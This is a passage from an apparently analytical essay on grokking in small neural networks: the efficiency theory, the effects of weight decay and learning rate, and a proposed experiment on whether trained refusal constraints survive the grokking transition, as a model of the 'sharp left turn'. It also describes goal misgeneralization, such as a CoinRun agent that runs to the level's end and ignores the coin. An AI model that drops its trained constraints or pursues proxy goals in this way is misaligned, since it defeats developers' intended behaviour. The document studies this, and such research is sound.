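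This is the best evidence for the theory. If the network kept the general solution simply because it had found it, removing training examples would do no harm. The result also bears on Soares's "attractor well", his idea that many different starting points lead to the same capabilities. Circuit efficiency gives a reason for such a well, since one circuit that handles every example needs less weight norm than memorizing them all. But in these networks the well exists only while there is enough data, so a network can lose the general solution after learning it.

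Networks can also lose generalization in a way that the theory doesn't predict. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports "anti-grokking", a substantial drop in test accuracy when training continues long after grokking. Unlike ungrokking, which requires a smaller dataset, this collapse came from longer training. A late failure of the constraint in the proposed experiment would therefore not necessarily result from the transition, so test accuracy has to be measured throughout.

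### Semi-grokking

Near D_crit, the two circuits need about the same parameter norm to produce equally large logits. The network might then settle on one of them, or on a mixture that gets some unseen sums right. Varma and colleagues call a delayed rise to middling test accuracy semi-grokking, which is possible under their theory but not guaranteed.

The team looked for semi-grokking by training 10 networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples (12–16% of the table). Of the 200 runs, at least 6 clearly showed it at the end of training. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels, before generalizing fully. One network with 1,532 examples reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. The team guesses that it had found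 a version of the generalizing circuit that needed a smaller norm.

Six runs out of 200 is modest support, especially since finding none would not have refuted the theory. The outcome also depended on the starting point, which shouldn't happen if a single critical dataset size governs it. One network that started from random parameters reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, but networks that had already grokked ended at that level with only 800–1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is oversimplified, because the starting parameters and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds, and those circuits differ in efficiency.

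Later work often uses "critical" in a different sense, for the smallest dataset on which a network generalizes within the time allowed. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put that limit at about 25% of the table and call generalization below it impossible. They trained for at most 30,000 epochs, whereas some of the runs with 12–16% of the table generalized fully after millions. Failure to grok within a normal number of epochs is therefore weak evidence of which circuit needs a smaller weight norm.

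The proposed experiment should use a dataset well above both limits. Close to D_crit, a network can remain a mixture of the two circuits for a very long time, so a constraint might survive only because the memorizing circuit did.

### Why the generalizing circuit comes second

Varma and colleagues did not explain why networks learn the generalizing circuit more slowly. Two later studies fill in part of the answer.

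In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tested whether the order of learning determines which networks grok. They trained small transformers of many sizes on half of each modular division table and timed how long they took to generalize. They timed memorization separately, on random answers containing the same amount of information. Larger networks did both faster, but memorization sped up more. Below a certain size, networks generalized with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set.

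Grokking should then begin at the network size where memorization becomes faster than generalization. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes followed almost the same order, but grokking began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. The fitted curves also implied that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. The researchers found five exceptions at primes up to 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. These results are good support for the slow-learning ingredient, but the networks timed for generalization may also have been memorizing, which could have changed the time.

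*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025), a mathematical analysis of networks with one hidden layer, gives a possible reason why memorization comes before generalization. In the memorization phase, the hidden layer is still random, and the output layer uses its activity to fit the training answers as well as it can. In Tian's account, the hidden layer receives a useful training signal only once this fit is in place, and it then learns features such as single frequencies.

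Weight decay has a different role here. Without it, the output layer can fit the training answers so well that no error remains for the hidden layer to learn from. Weight decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect, and the hidden layer learns general features from the remaining error. In Tian's experiment on addition modulo 71, networks with a small amount of weight decay grokked and networks with none did not. Varma and colleagues would expect the same outcome, so this result doesn't show which role weight decay plays.

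Tian presents the analysis as a foundation for the efficiency theory. The analysis reproduces the dependence on data, since the features that generalize are no longer stable when there are too few examples. But it uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, and its exact results for modular addition assume a simplified activation function.

### Disputes over the norm

The biggest limitation that Varma and colleagues acknowledge is that grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself mildly favours low-norm solutions, which would make their theory incomplete but not wrong.

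In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a delay between memorization and generalization requires the memorizing solution to have a higher norm than the general one. In their modular arithmetic runs, the squared norm at memorization was 7.5 to 28.5 times its value after grokking. On sparse parity, where a few of many inputs determine the answer, the norm ended higher than it began and none of 15 runs showed a delay. A follow-up from the same group observed grokking on sparse parity, so the training settings probably explain the missing delay better than the task does.

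That follow-up, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), also shows that the total norm does not have to fall. The team trained networks on addition modulo 59. After memorization, they rescaled all the parameters at every step to hold the total norm at 85%, 100%, 115% or 130% of its usual value at grokking. The networks grokked at all four levels, though later at the higher ones.

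Efficiency can explain why grokking still occurs when the total norm is fixed, because moving some of that norm from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one still produces larger logits and a lower cross-entropy. The result is evidence only against the simpler idea that grokking happens because the network shrinks to a particular size.

It is less clear how to measure efficiency in networks with layer normalization, which rescales activity inside the network, because much of the parameter norm there has no effect on the size of the output. When the same team added layer normalization to a transformer, the total norm at grokking varied widely, and only the norm of the output weights stayed consistent. A measure of efficiency for such networks would have to exclude the part of the norm that doesn't affect output size.

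Singh and colleagues reject the weight-norm explanation altogether. They trained a "teacher" network until it grokked addition modulo 113. They then trained a "student" on 20% of the addition table modulo 107, using the teacher's output probabilities as well as the correct answers. The student generalized quickly with or without weight decay, and its weight norm rose throughout.

But the teacher already had a general solution, and its probabilities can contain information about that solution that the answers alone do not. The experiment shows a second way for networks to generalize, but it doesn't show what drives grokking when a network has only the answers. In that case, the paper's own results favour weight decay, since networks trained on 30% of the table with neither a teacher nor weight decay failed to grok within 15,000 epochs.

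Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a rival theory in which a network gets stuck in a poor solution behind a barrier in the loss landscape, until random noise in training pushes it over. This theory doesn't require a memorizing circuit. When they deliberately started a 170-parameter network in such a state, it escaped abruptly after about 5,500 epochs, while a network with random starting parameters needed about 10.

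In Ersoy and Wiesner's account, the noise comes from training on small random batches. Nanda's and Varma's teams used the whole training set at every step, so their runs had no such noise, but their models still grokked. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that "grokking" covers several mechanisms. Escape over a barrier may explain some delays, but it can't explain those in the runs that support the efficiency theory.

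### The gap between two clusters

According to Varma and colleagues, the sudden jump in test accuracy depends on a gap in efficiency between circuits, not on efficiency alone. Modular addition has a cluster of efficient circuits that generalize and a cluster of inefficient ones that memorize, with nothing in between. If there were circuits of intermediate efficiency that got some of the unseen sums right, the network could move through them one at a time, and test accuracy would climb in small steps. The plateaus near the critical dataset size may be an example of this.

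Realistic tasks probably lack the gap. Predicting text draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and Varma and colleagues expect the circuits involved to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. Efficiency is also harder to define for these tasks, because no single circuit gets all the training examples right. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), a position paper, states that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have so far failed, and that the effect is generally weaker with larger datasets.

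Applied to the sharp left turn, the theory therefore supports a preference for general solutions more strongly than a sudden jump. Efficient general circuits could also displace collections of special cases in a large model, provided that some pressure favours efficiency. But claim 1b, that capabilities arrive in a discrete transition, would also require a gap between memorization and the general solution, as in modular addition, with no partly general circuits in between.

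## How the delay depends on training settings

Weight decay favors low-norm solutions, which explains why a network eventually stops relying on memorized answers, but not how long that takes. In published runs on modular arithmetic, the delay between memorization and generalization ranges from a few hundred steps to about a million. Anyone running the proposed experiment would have to choose a delay within that range.

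### Omnigrok and the shrinking norm

The simplest account of the delay comes from Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*. They measured how well a network can do at each parameter norm by rescaling the parameters to that norm after every training step. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high when the norm is too small to fit the examples and flat near zero above that. The test loss is U-shaped. It is lowest in a middle range and rises again at larger norms, where a network can fit the training examples in many ways that don't generalize.

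A network that starts above the middle range soon finds a nearby solution that fits its training examples. The training loss then has almost no slope, so weight decay is nearly the only thing still moving the parameters. It shrinks the norm exponentially until the network reaches the favourable range and generalizes. With w₀ for the starting norm, w_c for the critical norm and γ for the decay rate,

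w(t) ≈ w₀ · exp(−γt)

Setting w(t) equal to w_c and solving for t gives the delay:

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

In the update rule from the first section, each step shrinks the parameters by a fraction ηλ, so γ is ηλ per step. Suppose the norm has to fall from 60 to 20 and the learning rate η is 0.001. With λ = 1, the delay is ln(60/20) / 0.001, or about 1,100 steps. Halving λ to 0.5 doubles the delay to about 2,200 steps. Doubling the starting norm to 120 has a much smaller effect, adding about 690 steps when λ = 1.

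Liu and colleagues tested the formula on a transformer learning addition modulo 113 from 30% of the addition table. The delay was inversely proportional to weight decay over a roughly hundredfold range, although some random starting points consistently took longer than others. When they trained a small network to imitate another, weight decay changed the time to generalize but not the time to fit the training examples, as the account requires.

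In the imitation task, the delay also depended on the size of the initial weights. Networks that started with weights half the usual size generalized quickly at every decay strength. Those that started with weights twice the usual size generalized late with weak decay and not at all without it. Larger initial weights also produced delays in other tasks, including the handwritten digit task that Chou and colleagues later re-examined. On film reviews, a network with initial weights six times the usual size fit its 1,000 training reviews within about 100 steps but did not start to generalize until about step 1,000. The jump was less sharp than in arithmetic.

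Arithmetic networks grok even when their starting weights are not enlarged. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how the network represents numbers. With a random representation of the p numbers, the later layers have to sort on the order of p² separate pairs, but with a good representation they sort only about p cases. A starting weight norm that suits the random representation is therefore too large for the good one.

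### Checking the formula against the 2026 bounds

Truong and colleagues turned this picture into a theorem, the Norm-Separation Delay Law:

delay = Θ( (1/γ) · ln(V_mem / V_post) )

V_mem is the squared norm at memorization and V_post is the squared norm after grokking. The symbol Θ means that the delay lies between two fixed multiples of the expression. Because the law uses squared norms, its logarithm is twice the one in *Omnigrok*, but this factor of two doesn't matter because the multiples are unspecified. The proof assumes that once the network has memorized the training set, its output depends almost linearly on its parameters.

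The *Omnigrok* formula can be checked against their experiments without fitting anything. They trained ten networks at each decay strength on half of the addition table modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.001. The last two columns below are calculated from their reported averages.

| Weight decay λ | Steps to generalize | Delay after memorization | Delay from the *Omnigrok* formula |
|---|---|---|---|
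| 0.1 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 4,200 | 3,950 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 2,150 | 2,400 |
| 1.0 | 2,100 | 1,000 | 1,150 |

The formula comes within about 20% of the actual delay at every strength, but it requires the norm after grokking, which nobody knows in advance. Truong and colleagues' predictions of the delay, made at the moment of memorization, were off by 35% on average.

The total time grew only sixfold when decay fell from 1 to 0.1, which they attributed to changes in the norms. A simpler explanation is that the total includes memorization, which took longer under strong decay. The delay alone grew about twelvefold. This may also partly explain why Kataria found a weaker dependence. In a fit to 297 runs that grokked, the time to generalize was proportional to λ^−0.64, so halving the decay lengthened it by only 56%.

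Two other studies support the inverse relation. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves it for ridge regression, which fits a linear formula while penalizing large weights. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) tests 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay in networks learning addition modulo 23. Where the networks grokked, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay.

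The relation breaks down at strong decay, and Truong and colleagues' runs at weak decay were too short to test it. At a decay of 0.01, none of their networks generalized within 15,000 steps, but by the formula they would have needed about 100,000. At a decay of 2, only three of ten networks grokked, after more than 40,000 steps on average, and at 5 none did. The useful range of decay also depends on the network. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) used a network of 12,000 parameters to add modulo 10, and the share of runs that grokked was 20% with no decay, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. All ten of Truong and colleagues' networks had grokked at 1.0.

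Other penalties can replace weight decay. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) penalized the network's Jacobian, the table of slopes that measure how much each output changes when each input changes. They report that this brought on grokking much sooner than weight decay did, and they explain that weight decay limits these slopes only indirectly. Most of their experiments used images instead of arithmetic.

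### Learning rate and optimizer

The formula depends only on the product of learning rate and weight decay, so the two should affect the delay equally. This is roughly right over a moderate range. In their follow-up on the weight norm, Truong and colleagues changed the learning rate tenfold at a weight decay of 3. The time to grok changed sevenfold, while the norm at which the networks grokked stayed between 48.7 and 49.1.

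The formula fails at lower learning rates. In the experiments behind the delay law, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001, lengthened the average time by a factor of 120, from 840 steps to about 100,000. As one possible explanation, the team suggests that the norm at memorization may depend on the learning rate. But the formula includes the norm only through a logarithm, so the ratio of squared norms would have to rise from about 10 to several hundred thousand to account for the extra time.

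Elsewhere the dependence is weaker than the formula predicts. In Kataria's fit, halving the learning rate lengthened the time by only about 40%. In *Grokking and epoch-wise double descent in quantum neural networks* (2026), raising the rate 10,000-fold cut the median delay by slightly less than a factor of 1,000. A higher learning rate reliably makes the transition happen earlier, but researchers would have to measure how much earlier for each network.

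The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, can determine whether grokking happens at all. Most of these studies use AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so that even small gradients produce sizeable steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes steps proportional to the gradient. Truong and colleagues found that, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the network grokked in all five runs with AdamW and in none with SGD. Under SGD, weight decay shrank the parameters almost to zero before the network had memorized anything. They conclude that grokking needs an optimizer that lets the network memorize despite the decay. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) shows that grokking can still occur with SGD, at a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01.

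Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, argue that the optimizer itself causes the delay. A step that is too large for a sharply curved valley in the loss landscape overshoots and bounces out. For AdamW, the condition for staying in is

curvature < (2/η) · (√v + ε)

where v is a running average of the squared gradient and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In their account, the general solution lies in a sharply curved valley. After memorization the gradients are tiny, so v is small and the network can't settle there. It has to wait until fluctuating gradients raise v.

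For addition modulo 41, the curvature at the general solution was 721 times the limit set by ε alone. Because this figure leaves out √v, it shows that a network with gradients near zero would be locked out of that solution, but it doesn't establish that the fully connected network in the experiment was. That network's delay also disappeared for moduli of 67 and above, whereas other teams' transformers grokked at 97 and 113. The lockout explanation may hold for the fully connected network, but the norm account has support from more kinds of network.

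### The amount and kind of data

Of the settings in Kataria's fit, the data fraction had the steepest effect on the time to generalize. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that more data widens the range of norms at which a network generalizes, so the norm has less far to fall. (Below the critical dataset size, longer training doesn't help.)

The delay can also grow without generalization arriving any later. In ridge regression, according to *To Grok Grokking*, a smaller sample lengthens the delay mainly because the model fits its training examples sooner. A similar effect appears in Truong and colleagues' networks, which trained on half of the table at every modulus. As the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the time to memorize rose from 250 steps to 1,086 and the delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585. A small modulus therefore has an advantage for the proposed experiment, which needs a long delay.

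Irrelevant inputs lengthen the delay too. Miller and colleagues added 10 to 40 random bits to each example in six arithmetic tasks modulo 7. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits, presumably because the network could use them to tell training examples apart and had to learn to ignore them.

### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues' best-known curves come from a run without weight decay, so something else must be able to move a network away from memorization. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and Zhai, 2022) describes a cycle that repeats very late in training with AdamW-type optimizers, and connects it to grokking. In each cycle, or "slingshot", the last layer's weights grow rapidly, the training loss spikes, and the weights level off. Nanda and colleagues found that many one-layer transformers with weight decay grok without slingshots,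 so slingshots aren't necessary in general. They speculate that without weight decay, slingshots play its role by favouring the simpler solution.

Rounding errors may also affect the delay. Without weight decay, a network that has memorized its training set can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits. A 32-bit number stores only about seven significant digits, so when the correct logit exceeds the others by more than about 17, the other terms are too small to change the sum in softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. The computed probability of the correct answer is then exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0, so the example stops contributing to training.

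In some runs without weight decay, on datasets barely large enough for grokking, test accuracy started to rise and then abruptly stopped improving. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) attributes this to numerical errors in the softmax, which it calls "softmax collapse". The errors had removed the gradient from a large share of the training examples.

Quintin Pope attributes the slingshots themselves to rounding errors, which produce abnormal gradients that the optimizer passes on to the weights. The two effects could occur together, because once most gradients are zero, an optimizer that divides by the recent gradient size can turn a small remaining gradient into a large step.

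Pope tried to remove every source of such accidental help. He trained a network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, using a low learning rate, the whole training set in every step and 64-bit numbers for the loss. Test loss never fell in 30,000 steps. When he used batches of 50 examples, or a learning rate of 0.07, the network generalized within that time. Another researcher objected that a network without explicit regularization might need one to ten million steps to generalize. The experiment shows that smaller batches or a higher learning rate can speed up generalization, but it was too short to show that the network would never have generalized without them.

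In a third account, a network may first fit its training set through "lazy" learning, which mostly changes how the network combines the features its hidden layers compute and leaves the features themselves close to their random starting point. It would generalize only later, through "rich" learning, in which the features change. Miller and colleagues credit this account to Kumar and colleagues and to Lyu and colleagues, both in 2023. Kumar's team found that a form of grokking still occurs without any explicit penalty on complexity. The account is also compatible with a role for weight decay, which drives the change in features in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*.

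Changes in a model's features can't explain every delay, because a linear model has no features to change and can still generalize late. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) shows this with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The model separates two classes with a flat boundary. Late in training, the few examples closest to the boundary dominate, and if most of them belong to one class, they push the boundary off centre. The offset equals the model's bias term divided by the length of its weight vector. The bias settles at a fixed value while the weights grow only as the logarithm of time, so the boundary returns to the centre very slowly.

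By contrast, the linear and Gaussian-process models in Miller and colleagues' experiments did not grok without a penalty. Delayed generalization has several causes, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

### Ways to shorten or remove the delay

If the delay is the time a network takes to lose excess weight norm, then preventing the excess should remove the delay. Liu and colleagues started a modular addition transformer at 80% of its usual weight norm and held it there. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. Truong and colleagues fixed the norm only after their networks had memorized the training data, and those networks still grokked late.

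In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) restricted the size of a transformer's internal values. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector. Yildirim rescaled this vector to length 1 before and after every addition, so that only its direction could carry information, and limited the logits to between −10 and 10. When trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, standard networks took about 54,000 epochs on average to generalize, and the restricted ones took about 2,400. The restricted networks took 2,480 epochs without weight decay, so they did not need it to generalize quickly. They still used rotations, since keeping only their five strongest frequencies preserved more than 99% of their accuracy.

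The same restriction blocked generalization on another task, composing permutations of five objects. On this task, 8 of 10 standard networks grokked, after about 40,000 epochs on average. All 10 restricted networks memorized the training set but stayed near chance on the test set for 100,000 epochs, with or without weight decay. Yildirim interprets this to mean that fixing the length suits a task whose solution lies on a circle and hinders one that needs a different structure.

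Restricting attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much it draws from each input symbol, gave similar results. When Yildirim made standard networks draw equally on all symbols, they generalized on addition with no noticeable delay. This makes sense because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. The same restriction brought no real speed-up on permutations, where order matters.

### Using these settings in the proposed experiment

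A researcher can therefore choose almost freely when the transition happens. In the setup from the table above, generalization comes about 12,000 steps after memorization with a weight decay of 0.1, and about 1,000 steps after it with a weight decay of 1.

But the same settings may affect the constraint directly. Weight decay also shrinks the parameters that encode the constraint. The data fraction changes how many examples of it are in the training set. In arithmetic modulo 97, the rule "answer 0 when the first number is 5" covers 97 pairs, so training on 30% of the table includes about 29 of them, and training on half includes about 48. Softmax collapse could stop those examples from affecting training while the network still follows the rule. Yildirim's restriction removes the memorization phase, which is when the researcher would check compliance before the transition.

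If the *Omnigrok* formula holds, halving the weight decay doubles the number of steps before the transition, but the weight norm still shrinks by the same overall factor. Runs at different decay strengths could therefore help separate the effects of longer training and total shrinkage.

These settings have no counterpart in Soares's argument. Pope regards grokking as the product of moderately bad training settings, which are poor enough that the network memorizes first but include some weak regularization that eventually corrects this. He expects the developers of a highly capable AI to use better settings, so he doubts that findings about grokking will apply to such a system.

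The results on addition support the view that the delay is an artefact of training settings, since better settings remove it. They don't show that the general solution is also an artefact, because Yildirim's networks learned the rotation method without a long memorization phase. If a constraint failed only in networks that had spent a long time memorizing, the failure would be weak evidence about systems that generalize from the start.

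## Output rules as stand-ins for values, goals and preferences

The rule "answer 0 whenever the first number is 5" is only one possible constraint. Constraints differ in what a network must learn before it can follow them on unseen inputs, and this affects what the experiment can measure before and after the transition.

The four kinds below all use addition modulo 113, with 30% of the 12,769 pairs (about 3,830) used for training. In the first three, the network can output a "refuse" token as well as the 113 numbers.

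1. Arbitrary exceptions: the researcher picks 441 training pairs at random, and the network must refuse them.
2. A rule on inputs: the network must refuse whenever a is between 100 and 112.
3. A rule on results: the network must refuse whenever the sum, modulo 113, is between 100 and 112.
4. A preference between right answers: the task changes, and the network must give a number c whose square equals a + b modulo 113. If the sum is 4, both 2 and 111 are right, because 111² = 12,321 = 109 × 113 + 4. The network must choose the smaller root, 2.

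Each sum comes from 113 pairs, one for every value of a, so the result rule covers 13 × 113 = 1,469 pairs. The input rule covers the same number. For the preference, 56 of the sums have two roots, 56 have none (the network outputs a "none" token for these), and 0 has one, itself.

| Constraint | Pairs covered | In training | Held out | Needed to obey on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 441 | 441 | none | – |
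| Input rule | 1,469 | about 441 | about 1,028 | the first number |
| Result rule | 1,469 | about 441 | about 1,028 | the sum, at least roughly |
| Preference | 6,328 | about 1,898 | about 4,430 | the sum and its roots |

The training data contained about the same number of refusals for each of the first three constraints, so the number of examples would not explain a difference in compliance between them.

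### Exceptions have no pattern to learn

The exceptions are unrelated, so they provide no information about held-out pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point about memorized sums modulo 7, where a lookup table with a few stored answers contains nothing coherent about a pair outside it.

Exceptions without a pattern also take more information to describe. Specifying which 441 of the 3,830 training pairs to refuse takes about 2,000 bits, or yes-or-no choices, while specifying any 13 of the 113 numbers takes about 55, whether they are inputs or results.

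Networks can still store exceptions alongside a general solution. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, gave 35% of the training pairs random answers and trained small networks without weight decay. The networks learned those answers and also got nearly all the held-out sums right. Some neurons had weights concentrated in a few frequencies, as the rotation method requires. When the team deleted the other neurons, the networks lost the random answers but still added correctly. Deleting the neurons with concentrated weights had the opposite effect.

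Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a messier arrangement in networks with a different activation function. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, the network got nearly all held-out sums right, even with 80% of the training answers wrong. The discarded frequencies mostly held the wrong answers. Sorting whole neurons into two groups worked less well, so a researcher can't assume that exceptions are stored in separate neurons.

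Liu and Lu also found that networks learned the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones at the start of training. Refusals should be even easier to learn, since they all share one answer. A network would probably pass a compliance check on its exceptions early in the memorization phase, but passing would show only that it had memorized them.

### The same 13 numbers as inputs and as results

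The input rule doesn't require any addition. Each first number from 100 to 112 appears in about 34 training pairs, and the answer is always "refuse". A network that links those 13 symbols to the refuse token will also refuse on unseen pairs that start with them, even if it gets every other unseen pair wrong. The input rule is therefore the closest match to the early part of Soares's story, in which the alignment training seems to have worked. The network can have a constraint that generalizes before the transition, and the transition might destroy it.

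The result rule is just as short to describe, but the network can't apply it from either number alone. For every a, exactly 13 of the 113 values of b lead to a refusal, so knowing a leaves the chance of refusal at 11.5%, and the same goes for b. Until the network learns some form of addition, it can only memorize the 441 refusals in its training set. It has no general compliance to lose before then, so the test is whether it also refuses the other 1,028 pairs covered by the rule once it can add.

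A network that has memorized the refusal for 20 + 85 might use a shortcut and apply it to 85 + 20 as well. About 300 of the 1,028 held-out pairs appear in the training set in reverse order, so the researcher should score those pairs separately.

The second shortcut comes from choosing neighbouring results. At the lowest frequency of the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found, the results from 100 to 112 lie side by side on about a ninth of the circle. A single wave that peaks at 106 would pick them out:

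refuse score = cos(2π(a + b − 106)/113)

The network could use this wave to refuse correctly before it could distinguish 105 from 106. Choosing 13 scattered results instead would remove the shortcut.

The result rule also makes failures harder to interpret. Since every sum from 100 to 112 must lead to a refusal, these numbers never appear as correct answers in training. If the network stopped refusing 50 + 55, it might give a wrong number instead of 105, and the researcher could not tell whether it had dropped the constraint or never learned that part of addition. The input rule avoids this problem because all 113 answers still occur in training. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, both positions also share one embedding table, so the network can learn how 105 behaves from the pairs in which it comes second. The networks in Liu and Lu's experiments have separate weights for the two positions,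 so they could not learn about 105 this way.

### A preference can collapse into a habit

The preference constraint comes closest to the "free parameter" in Soares's argument, which is that skill at a task doesn't determine what the system uses it for. Squaring c and squaring 113 − c leave the same remainder, so knowing how to find roots gives no reason to choose one over the other. The rotation method could be adapted to this task by scoring each answer with

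cos(w(a + b − c²))

and the two roots would then tie exactly, at every frequency.

But the network can break the tie very easily. The larger roots are the numbers from 57 to 112, and none of them appears as a correct answer in training, so the network only has to learn to avoid those outputs. It can do this from the start, without adding or finding roots. It would then appear to prefer smaller roots when it had only learned which answers occur in training.

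Reversing the preference for some sums doesn't help, because each root belongs to only one sum and half the roots would still never appear. A better preference would depend on the inputs, such as the smaller root when a is below 57 and the larger one otherwise. Every root would then be correct for some pairs, and the network would have to choose between two outputs that it uses for other pairs.

The training loss should also reflect the idea that both roots are right. The standard loss treats 111 as simply wrong when the label is 2, so the preference is just part of the task. A researcher could instead use

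loss = −ln(probability of c + probability of 113 − c)

on most training pairs, which leaves the choice open, and enforce the preference only on a chosen subset. Compliance on the other pairs would then measure how far the preference spreads without being required.

### Goal misgeneralization

Alignment researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for cases in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, they rewarded an agent for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

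The reward was correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training. The agent learned to go right, although its developers intended it to reach the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the distinction between incompetence and a wrong goal matters. A system that plans with a better model of its environment should make fewer incompetent mistakes, but if its goal is wrong, the better model also makes it more effective at pursuing that goal.

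*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the concept to any learning system. In one arithmetic example, the prompt gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of requesting the values of two unknown variables and then evaluating an expression. When the next problem was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output the question "What's 6?" before the answer.

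Their definition requires that, in the new situation, the system is capable of the intended task, its behaviour does not fit that task, and its behaviour fits some other task. "Capable" means that a little extra training, or a suitable prompt, would make the system perform the intended task well much sooner than training from scratch would. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to have a "desire" to pursue it.

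An addition network could meet these conditions. Suppose that after the transition it gives the true sum on held-out pairs where the result rule requires a refusal. Its behaviour then fits "always add" instead of "add, but refuse these results". A researcher could check that it is capable of the intended task by training a copy on a few extra refusals and seeing whether it quickly refuses on the rest. The same method would help with the missing answers from 100 to 112. If a copy learns them all from a few true sums, the network already had most of what it needed to compute them.

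However, the definition applies only to held-out pairs. If the network stops refusing on the 441 training pairs, it is failing on its training data, which is not misgeneralization. Soares's scenario is about new situations, so held-out compliance is the more relevant measure, but there is no such measure for exceptions.

Even on held-out pairs, "goal" may overstate what the network has learned. Langosco and colleagues point out that capability failures and goal failures are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled answers. In reinforcement learning, knowledge of how the environment works corresponds roughly to capability, and the reward corresponds to the goal. The addition task has no such division, because refusing at 105 is one more output to compute. A network that doesn't refuse may have failed to compute that output rather than learned a different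 goal.

### Ascribing a goal to an addition network

One approach is to ask whether attributing a goal to a system helps predict what it does. This goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned it into a calculation. They describe a "device" by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimizes, then use Bayes' rule to find how probable each description is, given the system's behaviour.

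Langosco and colleagues tried this on simulated movements through a grid. A policy that always went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, even though this was the wrong place. For a policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly elsewhere, the probability was 6.7%.

Grokking does not show that a network has changed from a device into an agent, even though the network before grokking resembles the memorized route. The generalizing circuit also has a short description as a device, "output a + b modulo 113". Describing it as an agent that tries to give correct sums adds nothing, because it predicts exactly the same answers. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also builds on Dennett's idea and scores a system by how well a utility function predicts its behaviour. The network might well look goal-directed on such a measure, but this would mostly reflect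 how easy the test is to pass in a task with one step and one right answer.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter test, under which agents are, roughly, systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A trained addition network fails this test because its answers have no effect on which pair comes next and its parameters no longer change. The training program would alter the network if the labels changed, but that is a property of that program, not of the trained network.

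Some researchers doubt that there is a fact to discover about whether a system has goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that even a thermostat is worth studying as if it were an agent, whether or not it is one. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

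Researchers can look for more evidence of goals in a language model than in an addition network, which has an internal representation of the sum but no future state to represent and no sequence of steps to plan. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a model navigate small grids toward a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance. From its internal activity, they could decode plans several moves long and a rough map that included the positions of the model and the goal. The evidence was mixed, since the model still picked up a useless key in 17% of runs on a grid with no door to unlock.

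### The missing motive

A serious objection to the experiment is that an addition network has no goals for a constraint to obstruct, whereas in Soares's account, an AI drops trained habits that obstruct its goals. Even if giving correct answers counts as a goal, "refuse" is the correct answer on every training pair that the constraint covers, so that goal supports the constraint.

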